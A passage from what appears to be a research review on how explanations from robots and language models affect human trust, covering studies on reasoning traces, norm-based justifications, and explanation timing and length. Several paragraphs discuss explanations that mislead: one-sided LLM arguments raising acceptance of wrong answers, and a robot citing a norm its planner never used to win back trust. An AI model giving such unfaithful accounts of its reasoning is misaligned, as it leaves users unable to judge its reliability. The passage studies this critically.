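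The two studies may differ because of what their participants already knew. The user in the kitchen had set the task, so hearing the goal again added nothing. The people rating the driving explanations learned something from hearing the car's goal because they didn't know where it was going. Prior knowledge probably matters for norms too. The owner learns little from "I must not take other people's things" if she wrote that rule herself, but a visitor who has just asked for the lodger's can may need to hear it.

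### Can people tell when a machine is wrong?

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people a chance to catch mistakes, though in exam answers rather than robot actions. They showed high school graduates math, physics and chemistry problems that most of the graduates couldn't solve, along with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

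The study had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the model's answers. Each of the others also saw either the model's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. The last column gives the share of cases in which people said this material helped them understand how the model reached its answer.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Felt it helped them understand |
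|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | Not asked |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are right. Their figures fit that conclusion only for one-sided arguments. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Palod and colleagues also write that both kinds of explanation increased *false trust*, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. By that definition, however, false trust was highest (47.3%) among people who saw no explanation. It was lowest with arguments for and against (40.9%), followed by traces (41.9%).

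In this sample, only two-sided arguments both raised acceptance of right answers and clearly lowered acceptance of wrong ones. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a seven-point drop could easily be due to chance.

The ratings in the last column are a better reason for concern. People most often said that the one-sided argument helped them understand how the model had reached its answer, even though a different model wrote that argument afterward. They said this less often about the trace the first model had produced before answering.

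People also judged answers less accurately when they found the trace helpful. They had accepted 87% of the answers whose traces they called helpful and judged 56% of those answers correctly, compared with 36% and 67% for traces they called unhelpful. They rated the traces after judging the answers, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion. An owner reading the trace of a robot driven by a language model would be in much the same position, unless she could check the result herself.

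The next table shows what each of these five studies measured.

| Study | Liking or usefulness | Felt understanding | Stated trust | Correct prediction of the next action | Trust compared with reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kasenberg and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Winikoff | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Gyevnar and colleagues | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No | No |
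| Palod and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Two studies of planners come closer to filling the gaps. Krarup, Lindner and colleagues asked people to predict a robot's next moral verdict, and Sukkerd and colleagues asked people to judge whether a robot's route suited their own preferences.

*Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026) tests how people predict the movements of robots that signal where they are about to go. After each of ten short videos, participants choose what the robot will do next from a list that includes turning left and letting the pedestrian go ahead. They then rate their confidence in that prediction and their trust in the robot to move safely around people. Asking these questions separately helps identify people who are confident but wrong. Researchers could ask the same questions after a robot gives a spoken reason, preferably having participants predict what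 it will do in a new situation, such as when the lodger's can in the household example belongs to someone else.

### When an honest answer should lower trust

Winikoff predicted that better explanations would raise trust, as did Kasenberg and colleagues. That made sense for machines that behaved well, but a faithful explanation from a badly designed robot should lower trust.

The two shopping robots both leave the watch behind, one because its norm against theft has priority and the other only to save a step. An owner who saw only their actions would trust them equally. If both explain themselves faithfully, the second must say something like "Stealing the watch would have been no worse than leaving it, but it would have taken longer." She should then trust that robot less, even though it has done nothing wrong so far.

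Suppose people rate their trust in both robots at 3 out of 5 before hearing any explanation, and afterward rate the first at 4 and the second at 2. The explanations have done what the owner needed, but average trust is still 3. A researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that explaining had no effect, and one who tested only the second robot would conclude that explaining did harm. To detect the benefit, a study has to include robots that deserve trust and robots that don't, and measure whether explanations widen the difference in trust between them.

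An explanation should lower a person's trust only if it reveals something that makes the robot less reliable for that person's purposes. People who lost confidence in the pancake robot for using a spatula had learned nothing bad about it, so their loss of trust doesn't prove that the explanation worked.

Citing norms can also restore trust too easily. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* describes three experiments with 3,596 people on robots that break one norm to uphold another. Naming the norms and values behind an action softened disapproval and restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness more than a plain explanation did, even among people who thought the action was wrong.

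Some of that recovery may be warranted. A person who disagrees with a robot's choice can still be glad to learn that it was following a norm rather than ignoring norms. But that conclusion is justified only if the planner actually used the norm, and she can't tell that from the robot's explanation. A manufacturer could get the same benefit by having the robot cite a norm its planner never used, the kind of excuse Arnold and colleagues worried about.

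People do resist some invented reasons. In an experiment reported by Vonasch, a robot or a person offered someone a cookie together with two dollars, and explained the odd offer by claiming to have eaten cookies with friends. People found this implausible from a robot, trusted the robot less and accepted its offer less often. But how plausible an explanation sounds is a poor guide to whether it gives the robot's real reason. People might have believed a better-chosen lie, and they may mistake a true answer, such as "I chose the glasses because they came first in my list", for a malfunction.

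### When to explain, and how much to say

Wang and colleagues found that people wanted explanations mainly when the robot surprised them. Each point on a five-point scale of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3. Their model estimates that about 42% of people who were not at all surprised would want one, compared with about 89% of those in the middle of the scale. These estimates come from 120 responses by only 33 people, so the exact figures are uncertain.

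Their robot decides when to explain by keeping, for each action, a list of the actions a user expects next. If its next action isn't on the list, it explains the action and adds it. The list can start with familiar pairs, such as opening a door and going through it, and each user can have a separate one. This method takes little computation, but it treats an action as expected once the robot has explained it. A user may expect the robot to open the dishwasher before fetching cups and still be baffled when it opens the dishwasher during dinner.

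A robot can also explain itself too late. LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive or Proactive?*, argue that robots should explain failures they predict as well as those that have already happened. The same could apply to side effects. If the hospital robot says, "I'm about to take the short corridor, which may wake the patient in room 4," the nurse can send it the other way, which she couldn't do if it explained itself the next morning.

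Studies have found different effects of explanation length. Gyevnar and colleagues found that people rated longer explanations higher, while Winikoff's participants trusted the machines more after shorter ones. In the kitchen study, adding one redundant action to an explanation lowered its average rating from 4.38 to 4.06. The findings differ probably because the longer driving explanations included more information about what had happened, whereas much of the pancake robot's full answers described goals that everyone knew. If so, designers should focus more on whether each reason adds new information than on the number of words.

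The shopping robot's dialogues suggest a practical compromise in which the robot answers briefly and gives details only if asked. If it wrongly guesses the foil (the alternative the person had in mind), the person can correct it by saying, "No, I meant why didn't you wait?" However, participants read dialogues that already included the follow-up questions, so the study doesn't show whether people would think to ask them.

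That matters because a short answer can leave out what the owner would need to ask about, as "It belongs to the lodger" did with the shelf. The first answer should include any reason that would change what she is likely to do next, even if that makes it a little longer. The planner can help identify such reasons by checking whether its decision would change if she removed the obstacle the robot was about to mention.

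Participants in the five studies in the table read explanations in surveys, under no time pressure, so the results may not carry over to a street. When Emily Ackerman found a delivery robot in the curb cut as the walk signal was ending, even a well-worded contrastive explanation would have taken seconds she didn't have. A robot in that position should get out of the way first and, if it says anything, say which way it is moving. Once she was safely on the sidewalk, she could have asked why it had been standing there, provided it had kept a record.
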